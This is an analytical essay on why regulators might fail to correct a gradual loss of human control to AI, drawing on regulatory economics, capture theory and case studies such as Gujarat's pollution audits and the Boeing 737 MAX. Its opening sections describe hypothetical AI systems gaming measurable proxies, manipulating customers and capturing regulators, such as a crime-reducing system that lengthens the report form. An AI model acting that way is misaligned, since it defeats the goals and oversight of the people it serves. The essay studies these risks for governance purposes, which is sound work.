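# Why regulators might fail to correct a gradual loss of control to AI: capture, capacity, information and speed

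## Gradual loss of control and the steps by which regulators correct harm

Gradual loss of control is a slow and eventually irreversible decline in people's ability to steer their economy, state and culture as AI systems take over decisions. Companies, ministries and households hand over one decision after another, mostly for sensible reasons, and at some point they can no longer take those decisions back. This can happen without any AI system seizing power, unlike in the older picture of AI catastrophe, where one very capable system escapes its makers and quickly takes over.

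Modern states have agencies to correct slow harms, such as those that test drinking water, recall cars and pull medicines from the market. Four explanations recur for why regulators might still fail to correct a gradual loss of control to AI: they know less than the firms they oversee, they have too few staff or powers, they come to serve the industry's interests, or they work with rules that lag the technology. How much these explanations need to explain depends on what accounts of gradual loss of control claim, and two of those accounts have shaped the debate.

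### Two accounts of drift

In *What failure looks like*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that are hard to measure. Anyone who wants to persuade a man to vote for a candidate can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It is harder to help him judge whether that candidate would bring about the society he wants, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so it speeds up the pursuit of measurable goals far more than the pursuit of the rest. People will therefore direct it using proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for goals that are hard to measure. For example, profit stands in for value to customers, and the number of complaints stands in for the quality of policing.

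Improving a proxy also serves its goal under light optimization pressure, but the two diverge under heavy pressure. For example, the easiest way to reduce complaints may be to suppress them. Christiano expects companies to end up profiting by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and legislatures to end up passing laws that mainly look helpful. The result is drift, in which institutions move away from what people want as AI systems pursue measurable proxies for it.

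In Christiano's scenario, people at first notice each failure, fix the proxy and ban the worst abuses. When this work becomes too complicated for human reasoning, they delegate it to AI systems as well, and those systems pursue a measurable proxy for fixing the problem. Reform movements emerge but are poorly directed, and states that sharply slow AI development fall behind economically and militarily. Most people get richer throughout, and there may never be a point when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Christiano was describing what happens if researchers fail to build AI systems that try to do what their operators want. In the comments on his post, he said his median expectation was that they would succeed, at least well enough to avoid catastrophe.

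In Christiano's post, "a while" could end because people cannot understand the problem, cannot agree on a remedy, or cannot adopt one without falling behind rivals. Each of these failures needs a different fix. Donald Hobson, a commenter on the post, imagined a system that is told to lower the crime rate and responds by making the crime report form longer. People would soon spot the trick and patch it, and Hobson took some comfort in thinking that many rounds of patching would pass before the system found a trick that nobody noticed. But the example is also a reason for concern, because patching removes only the tricks that people notice.

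*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument, which has six claims. Economies, states and cultures currently serve people tolerably well, but this isn't guaranteed. People influence these institutions partly through deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly by being indispensable, because a government that depends on its citizens' work has a reason to look after them. Once AI systems do the work, both kinds of influence weaken and the institutions may drift away from serving people. Where institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. Problems in one institution spread to others, since wealth can be used to shape policy, which in turn affects who gains wealth. If enough institutions drift far enough at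 once, people lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

Kulveit and colleagues mention regulators only in passing, in a passage on governance gaps, an example about tobacco lobbying, a remark that firms oppose AI rules, and a proposal to use regulation as a stopgap. The larger problem with their argument is timing. Regulators are part of the state, which they argue drifts because it no longer needs people. But before that happens there is a period, possibly a long one, when citizens can still bargain with their votes, wages and taxes, and the argument has to explain why the state would not change course then. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies will already be spending their growing wealth on shaping policy and public opinion. This claim about industry influence in the early years needs its own evidence.

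*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, makes this complaint most bluntly. It argues that a slow problem leaves time to study it as it unfolds, that capable AI can help with the remedy, and that governments can regulate companies. It adds that the leading companies and states are few enough to coordinate, and that the incentive to act grows with the harm. The notes accept that a small number of people might end up with power. But they offer a guess that everybody losing power, even though alignment has been technically solved, is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Carl Shulman made a related argument in a reply under Christiano's post. He said that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to undo problems like manipulation by click-maximising algorithms, and that only people who had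 already lost the power to reverse such problems would lose control completely.

Both sides treat correction as a single event that either happens or does not, which makes their disagreement hard to settle. Treating it this way also leaves accounts of gradual loss of control open to a more basic objection.

### The vagueness objection

On its own, the claim that "institutions fail" fits any outcome, because inaction counts as failure and any law can be called too weak or too late. It could also describe almost any social problem, from unaffordable housing to online gambling. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, asked under Christiano's post whether it described a future catastrophe or just current events. Christiano had partly conceded the point in the post, writing that over the short term the forces at work would not look so different from corporate lobbying against the public interest. Lobbying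 has produced a lot of bad policy, but later governments were free to repeal much of it. Anyone who argues that control will be lost to AI gradually has to explain why later governments would not be free to do the same in this case.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the same criticism from a sociological perspective. He examines the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and finds that both include feedback processes that increase the danger but none that restrain it. Both treat people as onlookers, whereas people have repeatedly organised to resist disruptive technology, from the English machine-breakers of 1811 to the Hollywood writers who struck for protective rules on AI in 2023.

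Jedlička's argument is a valid criticism of how the scenarios are built, but it is weaker as evidence that resistance would succeed. He grants that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived and that present protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. "People will resist" is also as vague as "institutions will fail" until someone specifies who resists, by what means and against which decision.

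Some later work tries to identify which part of the correction process fails. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) points to an assumption behind many governance proposals, such as public registers through which people can contest automated decisions. A register needs maintenance, expert auditors and challengers with the standing to bring a case, and the proposals assume that human institutions will still be able to supply these after years of disuse. In the paper's modelling, such measures slow the loss of control but don't prevent it. A model can show what follows if institutional capacity declines, but not whether it is declining. People can check that by examining institutions' budgets, staff and powers, which makes this explanation easier to test than the general claim that institutions fail.

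### Six steps from harm to repair

A regulator is a public body whose job is to make an industry follow rules or standards. For AI, the two that matter most here are the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, and CAISSI, the US Commerce Department centre that tests frontier AI models. CAISSI was called CAISI until 2026 and, before that, the US AI Safety Institute. Older agencies for finance, medicines or data protection also deal with AI in their own fields.

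Correcting a harm takes any regulator six steps. Suppose a degreasing solvent is seeping from a factory into a town's wells.

1. Detecting the harm. Doctors see more kidney disease than they expect, or a laboratory finds something odd in the water.
2. Tracing its cause. The town has a dry cleaner, an old landfill and two factories. Someone has to sample the groundwater and work out which of them is leaking.
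3. Deciding to act. The factory employs a tenth of the town, and the agency's leadership must conclude that the harm justifies a fight.
4. Having the legal power. The water statute must cover this solvent and let the agency issue an order against the owner.
5. Enforcing. Inspectors visit, the owner appeals, and the agency needs lawyers and fines large enough to outweigh the savings from leaking.
6. Reversing the damage. Pumps and filters may clean the groundwater over decades. They do nothing for the people who have already fallen ill.

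The whole sequence is less likely to succeed than any single step. If each of the six steps had a 90 per cent chance of success, independent of the others, the sequence would succeed about 53 per cent of the time. But a slow harm gives a regulator repeated chances. An agency with a 10 per cent chance of completing the sequence in any given year would have about an 88 per cent chance of completing it within twenty years. This is why critics are confident that a gradual problem can be corrected.

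The argument holds only if each year's chance of correction is independent of the last. An agency that failed last year because the statute did not cover the solvent will fail this year for the same reason. A credible account of failed correction therefore needs either an obstacle that persists or a deadline. The deadline would be lock-in, a state that can no longer be reversed, or only with losses no one can bear. Jedlička uses the word more loosely, for any choice that has become difficult to undo, such as a country's railway gauge. Lock-in in this looser sense is common and societies live with it, so examples of it cannot establish that a gradual loss of control would lead to lock-in in the stricter sense.

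### Where each proposed failure breaks the chain

Information asymmetry is a gap between what a regulated firm knows about its product and what the regulator knows. It causes detection and tracing to fail. The factory manager knows what is in the drums and how much has gone missing, while the agency tests the water for a list of substances that does not include the solvent. Likewise, an AI developer sees its internal test results and usage records, while an outside regulator sees only what the developer publishes or must hand over by law. A duty to disclose can close this gap when the firm has the knowledge, but it does little in the late stage of Christiano's scenario, when the firm does not understand its systems either.

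Regulatory capacity is the staff, skills, money, technical access and legal powers a regulator has for its task. A shortage most directly affects the fourth and fifth steps. The agency may know who is leaking but be unable to issue the order, or it may issue the order but have only two inspectors for the whole county. A shortage also weakens detection, because the agency needs people to run the tests.

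Regulatory capture disrupts the decision step. The term means policy that departs from the public interest because the regulated industry influenced those who make or enforce it. In the town, the agency has its evidence, but the director orders another study after some lunches with the factory's owner. One channel for such influence is the revolving door, the movement of staff between a regulator and the firms it regulates, though this movement also brings in people who understand the product. Capture can also affect other steps, as when an industry persuades legislators to reduce an agency's powers or inspectors to be lenient. A harmful policy counts as capture only if the industry's influence caused it. If a town's voters keep a leaking factory open because they want the jobs, they may have chosen badly, but that is not capture. Likewise, a weak rule on AI is not by itself evidence of capture.

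The pacing problem is the growing gap between the speed of a technology and the speed at which law adapts to it. Correction fails at the legal power step, because by the time the legislature adds the solvent to its list, the factory has switched to another one. Delay also makes the last step harder, because the longer the leak runs, the more there is to clean up, and some of it may be impossible to clean up. Of the four failures, this one depends most on lock-in. If the damage stays reversible, a late rule still works, despite the heavy damage done in the meantime.

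Confusing these failures leads to the wrong remedy. A bigger budget will not help if an agency's leaders do not want to act, and full disclosure will not enable an agency to act if it lacks the legal powers. The failures can also reinforce each other. For example, an agency that cannot afford its own experts will rely on the industry's, and its staff may come to see the problem as the industry does.

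### Correction without the regulator

Harm can still be corrected when a regulator fails, as critics of the gradual accounts rightly insist. The townspeople can sue, and a court can order the factory to stop and to pay even if the agency does nothing. A newspaper can trace the leak. Voters can replace the council, lenders and customers can drop the company, and its workers can strike.

These other groups and institutions can each carry out only some of the steps in correcting harm. Journalists detect harms and push others towards a decision, but they cannot enforce one. In markets, buyers punish harms that they notice and bear themselves, but they buy more of an AI product that serves them well at everyone else's expense. Voters can bring about both a decision and new legal powers, but only every few years and on matters that have caught their attention. Courts can enforce decisions, but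 they usually need a claimant who can trace an injury to a defendant, which is much easier for a poisoned well than for a loss of influence spread thinly over a whole population.

An account of how failed regulation leads to gradual loss of control must therefore show that these routes also fail, and that they fail together. Kulveit and colleagues offer a common cause. If AI systems displace human labour and thought throughout society, voting and consumer choice weaken, and the state has less reason to listen to people. In Christiano's scenario, the same pursuit of proxies corrupts companies, police forces and legislatures. A shared cause like this would undermine the hope that repeated attempts at correction will eventually succeed, because every corrector would keep failing for the same reason. But on Kulveit and colleagues' argument, the cause they describe takes full effect only once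 human work has lost much of its value. Until then, the correctors mostly fail or succeed independently of one another.

Other ways of correcting harm already depend partly on regulators. A lawsuit, scandal or election often leads to a new statute that an agency must enforce, so a regulator without staff or will can undo a correction that began elsewhere.

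## The view that regulators lack the information and staff to act

On this view, regulators try to correct the problem but fail. A regulator's staff may want to protect the public and be free of industry influence, yet still miss a leak at a factory, or find it and be unable to make the factory stop it. If this explanation is right, putting more honest or more determined people in charge will not help.

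### What a firm gains from knowing more

Economists distinguish between hidden knowledge and hidden action. Hidden knowledge is a fact that the firm has and the regulator lacks, such as how much solvent is missing from a factory's drums. Hidden action is conduct that the regulator cannot observe, such as whether the factory's night shift closes the valves. At an AI developer, the result of an internal safety test is hidden knowledge, and the effort that staff put into the test is hidden action. Neither requires the firm to deceive the regulator. *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation* (Armstrong and Sappington, 2005) attributes the firm's better information to its running production every day, dealing directly with customers and having more resources.

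A firm can profit from knowing something its regulator doesn't. *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982) provides the standard model. For example, a water company might be able to supply a unit of water for either $6 or $10, where only the company knows which. The regulator wants the price to equal the cost, and at $10 customers would buy 100 units. If the company's cost is $6, it can claim the cost is $10 and make $4 on each of the 100 units, or $400 in total. The regulator can therefore get the truth only by letting the company earn at least $400 when it reports its cost honestly. Economists call this profit an information rent.

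The regulator can reduce the rent, but at customers' expense. In Armstrong and Sappington's simplified version of the model, the regulator sets a price above $10 for any company that reports high costs, and takes back the extra revenue through a charge. Suppose the price is $12 and customers then buy only 80 units. A company that exaggerates its costs now gains $4 on each of those units, or $320. But if the company's costs really are $10, its customers pay too much and go without 20 units they would have bought at $10. Even under the best available policy, an efficient company keeps some rent and an inefficient company's customers pay too high a price.

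An information gap does not always do this much harm. If the regulator knows what each unit costs but not how many people want water, it can set the price at unit cost, cover the company's fixed costs, and ignore the company's better knowledge of demand. Armstrong and Sappington also describe a case in which the firm receives the whole benefit that its decisions bring to society, so it has every reason to use its knowledge well, although the public may resent how much it earns. The equivalent in safety would be a firm that paid in full for every harm it caused and therefore wanted to find its own leaks. But firms rarely pay for harm that builds up over decades and is spread thinly across millions of people, so they gain most by keeping quiet about it.

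### Patrols and alarms

A regulator can look for problems itself or wait for others to report them. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, called these approaches police patrols and fire alarms. They were writing about how the US Congress supervises federal agencies, but the distinction also applies to agencies that supervise firms. On a police patrol, the overseer examines a sample of activity on its own initiative, and most of it turns out to be fine. With a fire alarm, the overseer gives affected people a way to complain and investigates their complaints.

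McCubbins and Schwartz thought that alarms usually worked better than patrols. In *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, Cameron and Gordon (2021) explain the argument that other people do the work of gathering information, and officials behave better because they know someone may complain. An overseer that seldom patrols may therefore still be exercising oversight.

Agencies with few inspectors often have little choice but to rely on complaints. Dasgupta and Wheeler report in *Citizen Complaints as Environmental Indicators* (1996) that the pollution agency of Rio de Janeiro state used nearly all its inspections to follow up complaints in the mid-1990s. To check whether complaints lead inspectors to the worst pollution, they used data from China, where environmental authorities were receiving more than 130,000 complaints a year. They compared each province's complaint rate with its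 emissions, income and literacy between 1987 and 1993.

A 1 per cent increase in dust per square kilometre was associated with about 0.2 per cent more complaints. Sulphur dioxide and organic water pollution had no measurable effect, although research in Beijing and Shenyang suggested that sulphur dioxide might be damaging people's health even more than dust. This is probably because people can see dust. A 1 per cent rise in literacy was associated with nearly 2 per cent more complaints. An agency that followed the complaints would therefore have sent its inspectors to dusty provinces with high literacy. The sulphur dioxide figures cover only three years, so a small effect may have gone undetected, but a bias towards visible harm is to be expected.

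Alarms can work very well once a harm is known. *Citizen Participation and Government Accountability* describes a nationwide experiment in China that randomly varied how citizens' appeals about breaches of pollution standards reached regulators or the firms responsible. When citizens appealed to the regulator publicly on social media, later violations fell by 60 per cent. But these citizens already knew about a violation, so their appeals only had to put pressure on the regulator to act.

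A gradual loss of control would give people much less to complain about. If a hospital's doctors slowly stopped checking the treatment advice they get from an AI system, no patient could name the day this went wrong, and a patient who did badly could not know what an attentive doctor would have prescribed. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) describes fire-alarm oversight as the kind that follows when something goes badly wrong, usually with headlines. The change at the hospital may never make headlines. Incident reporting for AI is also a form of fire-alarm oversight, and it suits sudden failures better than slow ones.

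Cameron and Gordon also point out that people complain when an official wrongly refuses them something, but not when the official wrongly grants it. In the same way, a manager who gets a quick and convenient answer from an AI system has no reason to report that nobody checked it. They add that people who raise the alarm too often are ignored even when they are right, and that the target of a warning can dismiss it as fake unless listeners can easily verify it. A warning that people are losing influence over their institutions is among the hardest to verify.

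If nobody reports problems, the regulator has to look for them itself, which requires inspectors and some idea of what they should look for.

### When the firm does not know either

Disclosure rules cannot help when the firm has not understood the danger either. Advanced AI may often put regulators in this position.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, ask whether governments could approve the most advanced AI models the way the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. The FDA knows roughly what can go wrong with a drug. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, so scientists have standard ways to measure liver damage, statistics on how often it occurs and long experience of how it affects patients. A regulator of advanced AI may be able to list possible harms but not estimate how likely they are. The list may also leave out harms that nobody has imagined, and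 more capable models can create new routes to harm.

Testing gives regulators only part of the information they lack. In red-teaming, testers try to provoke an AI system into harmful behaviour, but they can try only what they think of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests of financial institutions before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Publishing those results in full would have falsely reassured more people.

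The regulator in Baron and Myerson's model is well informed by comparison. It knows that a unit of water costs either $6 or $10, and how likely each cost is. Armstrong and Sappington point out that models of this kind assume a regulator that understands exactly how its own knowledge is limited. Such a regulator can work out what the firm's information is worth and pay the firm to reveal it, but this only works if the firm has the information.

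A firm may, however, be unaware of a danger because it has chosen not to look. A duty to disclose can discourage it from looking, since it would have to reveal any damaging results. Carpenter and Ezell note that AI developers may never have documented some details of their internal testing. A duty to test, backed by a sanction, would address this problem. Drug companies run more trials than they otherwise would because they cannot sell a drug until the FDA is satisfied. Once the drug is on sale, the FDA has less leverage. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs the FDA approved in 2008, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments.

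Disclosure and compulsory testing will do little about a harm that nobody knows how to measure, which is a serious problem for addressing gradual loss of control. A developer can count how many decisions its customers hand over to its model, but it can't determine from that count whether the customers could take those decisions back, and no standard test would show this either.

Shared ignorance explains a delay more readily than a permanent failure. Scientists also had to learn how to measure liver damage, and Carpenter and Ezell say that their doubts about AI are not a proof of impossibility. Better tests, and evidence from AI systems in use, could make a previously unimagined harm familiar. Ignorance leads to permanent failure only if the damage becomes irreversible before anyone has learned to measure it.

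### What it takes to deter a firm

A regulator that knows what to look for still needs staff to find it. Economists usually reason that a firm concerned only with money will comply if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the cost of complying.

Suppose a factory would pay $50,000 a year to treat its waste, and the fine for dumping it is $400,000. Dumping is cheaper unless the chance of a fine is above 12.5 per cent a year. The region has 4,000 factories, and each inspector can visit 20 of them a year.

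| Inspectorate | Yearly chance of a fine | Expected fine | Cheaper course for the factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 inspectors | 5% | $20,000 | Dump |
| 20 inspectors | 10% | $40,000 | Dump |
| 60 inspectors | 30% | $120,000 | Comply |
| 60 inspectors who miss two violations in three | 10% | $40,000 | Dump |

Doubling a small inspectorate has no effect in this example, because the chance of a fine is still too low to change the factory's behaviour. A sixfold increase works, but only if the inspectors recognise the violations they see. If they miss two out of three, the large inspectorate deters no better than the one with 20 people. Shortages of staff and information therefore make each other worse.

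Real factories differ in their costs, and many care about their reputation or obey the law regardless of the fine, so compliance would rise more smoothly than in the table. An agency could also raise the fine instead of hiring more inspectors. With ten inspectors, a fine of just over $1 million would make dumping unprofitable. But courts may be reluctant to ruin a firm over one violation, and a firm cannot pay more than it has.

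Some industries have large inspectorates. Carpenter and Ezell report that US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and that bank regulators see hundreds of indicators for each institution every quarter. No AI regulator has close to that many staff. Two field experiments in the Indian state of Gujarat suggest that whether AI regulators should start by hiring depends on what the new staff would know.

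### Two experiments in Gujarat

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board is responsible for about 20,000 industrial plants. From 1996, plants with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly report from a private auditor, whom they chose and paid themselves.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more if their readings matched the engineers'.

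In 29 per cent of audits under the old system, the auditor reported pollution below the legal limit when it was actually above it. Many of these false readings were just under the limit. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, which suggests that auditors often did not take all the samples.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant falsely. The improvement did not come from hiring better auditors, because audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully where the new rules applied. Plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest drop, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants, for which the board reserved its heaviest penalties. Duflo and colleagues made several changes at once, so they could not say how much each contributed.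 But the plants in this comparison cut pollution without any extra visits from the board's own inspectors.

In the other experiment, described in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues doubled the rate of inspection for one group of plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly because, they argue, the random visits went to the wrong plants. When the board chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and those it expected to be dirtiest as often as ten times. Using a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimated that a visit chosen by the board reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. But the board still had poor information about pollution, and the model implied that better monitoring would have reduced emissions.

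These results suggest that an agency should improve its information before hiring more inspectors, not that hiring them is a waste of money. An agency that hires first will send many of its new inspectors to places where they find little. Inspectors whom the board could direct would probably have achieved more than the random visits did, though perhaps less than the existing visits, since the board was already visiting its main suspects. The audit reform also cost money, as it nearly doubled the fee for an audit and required engineers to repeat the readings, but it made the reports, which the board had mostly been filing away unread, worth reading.

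The reform also had advantages that an AI regulator may lack. The auditors were measuring known pollutants against a fixed limit, and another engineer could repeat a reading within days. The board also had the power to punish plants and used it. In the board's files, Duflo and colleagues linked 8,627 inspections to 4,269 subsequent actions, from warning letters to orders cutting off a plant's electricity. Truthful reports would have mattered much less to the plants if the board had been unable to act on them.

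### Handing the checks to the firm

An agency that cannot hire enough inspectors can let the firm's own employees do the checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long relied on this to certify aircraft. In March 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that the FAA would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. At Boeing, around 1,500 employees had authority to act for the FAA, and an FAA office of just over forty people supervised them.

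The Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in 2017, had new software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without a pilot's command. Boeing originally designed MCAS to act only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, but during development it extended the software to lower speeds and allowed it to move the tail stabiliser about four times as far. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

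Boeing already had some of the information the FAA lacked. The House transportation committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and had found the result catastrophic. Boeing employees with authority to act for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. On the finished aircraft, MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and faulty readings activated it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

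Delegation had spared the FAA from hiring thousands of people, but it left much of the knowledge that the checks produced with Boeing. The FAA's engineers saw less of the design, so they were less able to judge which parts deserved their attention. That same judgement had made the inspectors in Gujarat useful. The people doing the checks also depended for their salaries on the company that wanted the aircraft approved, much as Gujarat's auditors had depended on the plants.

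Missing information only partly explains what went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency then knew enough to ground the aircraft, but it decided to let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

That changed within days of the second crash, when regulators around the world grounded the MAX, and in 2020 Congress tightened the rules on delegation. A crash is hard to overlook, investigators can trace it to a sensor, and it helps an agency argue for a bigger budget. An agency facing a slow harm has a much harder time making its case, because it needs inspectors to find the evidence that would persuade the legislature to pay for them. This circular problem is the best reason to think that a shortage of information or staff could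 persist year after year, rather than the regulator having a fresh chance to act each year.

Outsiders can break the circle, as researchers did in Gujarat when they raised the money to try a different kind of audit. But the audit scheme had been running for 13 years by then, and the board, the auditors and the plants all knew its reports were unreliable and had told the researchers so. Explaining why it went on for so long requires looking at who benefited from unreliable reports.

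## The view that industry bends regulators to its interests

Gujarat's plants benefited from unreliable audits. A false reading spared a plant the cost of cleaning up and helped the auditor keep a customer, while the harm was spread in small amounts among everyone who breathed the air. Similar interests could explain why a regulator does nothing, year after year, about a harm it can see and has the power to stop. On this view, the regulator holds back because the industry has influence over its staff or the politicians who direct them.

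### Concentrated gains and scattered losses

George Stigler (1971) argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. Economists had long assumed that governments regulate industries to protect the public. The state can help an industry by keeping out new competitors, fixing prices and hampering rival products, and the industry can give politicians the votes and money they need in return.

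One of Stigler's examples was the US quota on oil imports, which cost the public at least $5 billion a year. That was roughly $25 per American, too little to make most people study oil policy or change their vote, but the oil industry had billions at stake. A politician who opposed the quota would face determined opposition from the industry and get little credit from the public. Stigler doubted that anyone could win office by uniting the scattered opponents of oil quotas, farm subsidies and unnecessary navy shipyards. He also reckoned that the industry would have been just as satisfied with $2.5 billion in cash, about half of what the quota cost the public, if existing refiners had not had to share the cash with every newcomer.

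Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to the roads. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across 48 states, limits were stricter where railways made shorter hauls, which trucks threatened most, and looser where farmers owned many trucks or the roads were good. These three factors accounted for half the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Stigler acknowledged that a similar test on occupational licensing gave weaker results.

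Industry usually does not get regulated prices as high as a monopolist would charge, and Sam Peltzman explained why in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). Suppose that water costs $10 a unit to supply, that customers buy 100 units at that price, and that they buy five fewer for each dollar the company adds. The first added dollar brings the company $95 in profit and costs its customers $97.50. The tenth brings the company only $5 more and costs its customers another $52.50. A politician who needs support from both will let the price rise, but will stop it well before the tenth dollar. Capture is therefore usually partial, and it goes furthest on issues the public notices least.

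Peltzman still holds a moderate version of Stigler's view. He points out that safety tests for new drugs may do good on balance and still favour large companies, which can afford them more easily than small ones (Conversable Economist, *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*, 2022).

On this theory, a failure to correct harm can persist because each new attempt meets the same organised industry and the same inattentive public.

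### When a regulator hides what it knows

Stigler said little about what happens inside an agency. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) models an agency that gathers information for a legislature. If the agency finds evidence against a firm, it can report it or pretend to have found nothing. The legislature cannot tell whether an agency that reports nothing is hiding evidence.

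In their model, the regulator hides a finding if the firm's gain from silence, minus what is lost in passing that gain to the regulator, exceeds what the legislature pays for disclosure. Suppose an inspector discovers a leak that would cost a factory $200,000 to fix. The factory cannot safely hand over cash, so it offers a less direct reward, such as later consultancy work, which costs it two dollars for every dollar of value to the inspector. The reward can therefore be worth at most $100,000. If the inspector can expect a promotion worth $60,000 for reporting the leak, both sides can gain from a deal. The factory could spend $140,000 on a reward worth $70,000, which would leave the inspector better off by $10,000 and the factory by $60,000.

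The legislature could prevent the deal by raising the reward for disclosure above $100,000. It could also ban gifts and make inspectors wait before joining the industry. If those rules meant that giving an inspector one disguised dollar cost the factory four dollars instead of two, the factory could offer no more than $50,000. Or the legislature could reduce what the factory gains from silence, for example by sharing the cost of the repair. If silence were worth only $100,000 and a disguised dollar still cost two, the factory could offer at most $50,000.

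Laffont and Tirole emphasise this last remedy, but it has a drawback. If a regulator reimburses a water company's costs, for instance, the company gains little by hiding how low they are, but it also has little reason to reduce them.

The model connects capture to the information shortages in the previous explanation. An industry has more power when the legislature knows much less than the industry does, because the legislature then has more difficulty telling when the agency is withholding what it found. An agency that has found nothing has nothing to withhold, so capture requires a regulator that knows more than the legislature. This differs from the failure of a regulator that simply knows too little.

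The example also assumes that the legislature wants the truth. If legislators would rather not hear about the leak, the inspector gains nothing by reporting it and may suffer for it. The inspector would then stay quiet for a very small favour, or for none at all.

### Influence without a bribe

The consultancy work in the example is one form of the revolving door. An official who hopes to work in the industry has a reason to please companies long before any of them offers a job, even if they never discuss it. The industry may also be the only other place where the official can use years of specialised training. A long ban on such moves makes it harder for companies to reward favours with jobs, but it may also discourage skilled people from joining the agency.

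Officials can side with an industry without expecting anything in return. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture, and explains it through identity, status and personal relationships. People are more easily persuaded by those they see as members of their own group, those they look up to, and those they will meet again. A bank examiner who went to the same university as the bankers and admires their success may come to see their view of risk as common sense. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues include cultural capture in their survey of industry influence, but call it less clear-cut than other kinds because firms may merely take advantage of existing social ties. Cultural capture is also hard to distinguish from honest persuasion, because the industry is sometimes right.

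Wendy Wagner (2010), another legal scholar, described information capture, in which firms overwhelm a regulator with material. US agencies must let anyone comment on a proposed rule, and a court can send the rule back if the agency ignored a significant objection. The law sets no limit on how much people may submit. If 20 companies each send 5,000 pages, an official who reads 50 pages a day will need about eight working years to read them all. The agency can hire more readers, delay the rule or soften it to avoid a lawsuit. Consumer and environmental groups, which have far fewer staff, may stop taking part because they cannot follow the argument. More disclosure, the usual remedy when a regulator lacks information, can make this problem worse.

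### What would count as proof

Almost any disappointing rule can look like evidence of capture, because industry can influence regulators in so many ways. Stigler encouraged this reasoning by proposing that scholars infer a regulation's purpose from its effects. The economist Roger Noll objected that every regulation makes some people richer and others poorer, so scholars who look for winners will always find them.

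In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) set a stricter standard. Anyone who alleges capture should first say what the public interest requires, in terms that others could refute. They should then show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, that the industry intended this shift, and that its actions plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. It is not enough to show that the industry had a motive or that it benefited, since firms can profit from an agency's mistakes or from a rule that serves everyone.

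This standard excludes even a letter that scholars have often quoted as evidence of capture. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railways. He predicted that the commission would come to see things as the railways did and would shield them from harsher laws. As Carpenter and Moss point out, the letter shows only what one interested observer expected, and testing his prediction would require examining the commission's decisions.

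Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real cases. It is especially hard to meet for cultural capture, because an investigator would have to show that firms set out to shape officials' thinking for private gain.

They also distinguish degrees of capture. Suppose a safety rule would bring the public a net benefit of $100 million a year, and lobbying reduces this to $60 million. That is weak capture, because the public is still better off with the rule than without it. Under strong capture, the rule does net harm, and the public would gain if the government scrapped or replaced it. In their conclusion to the same book, Moss and Carpenter suggest that most regulatory systems, perhaps all, are weakly captured and that strong capture is far less common.

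That is reassuring for harms that add up steadily, since an agency that prevents 60 per cent of the damage has done most of its job. But if the damage becomes irreversible at some point, a weakened rule might only postpone the loss, even if it does some good every year until then.

The oil companies in Stigler's example wanted more regulation to keep competitors out, but a firm that is causing harm usually wants less. Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for cases where an industry gets rules or enforcement weakened. This kind of capture is the most relevant to a gradual loss of control to AI, although a large AI developer could also favour rules that burden its smaller rivals.

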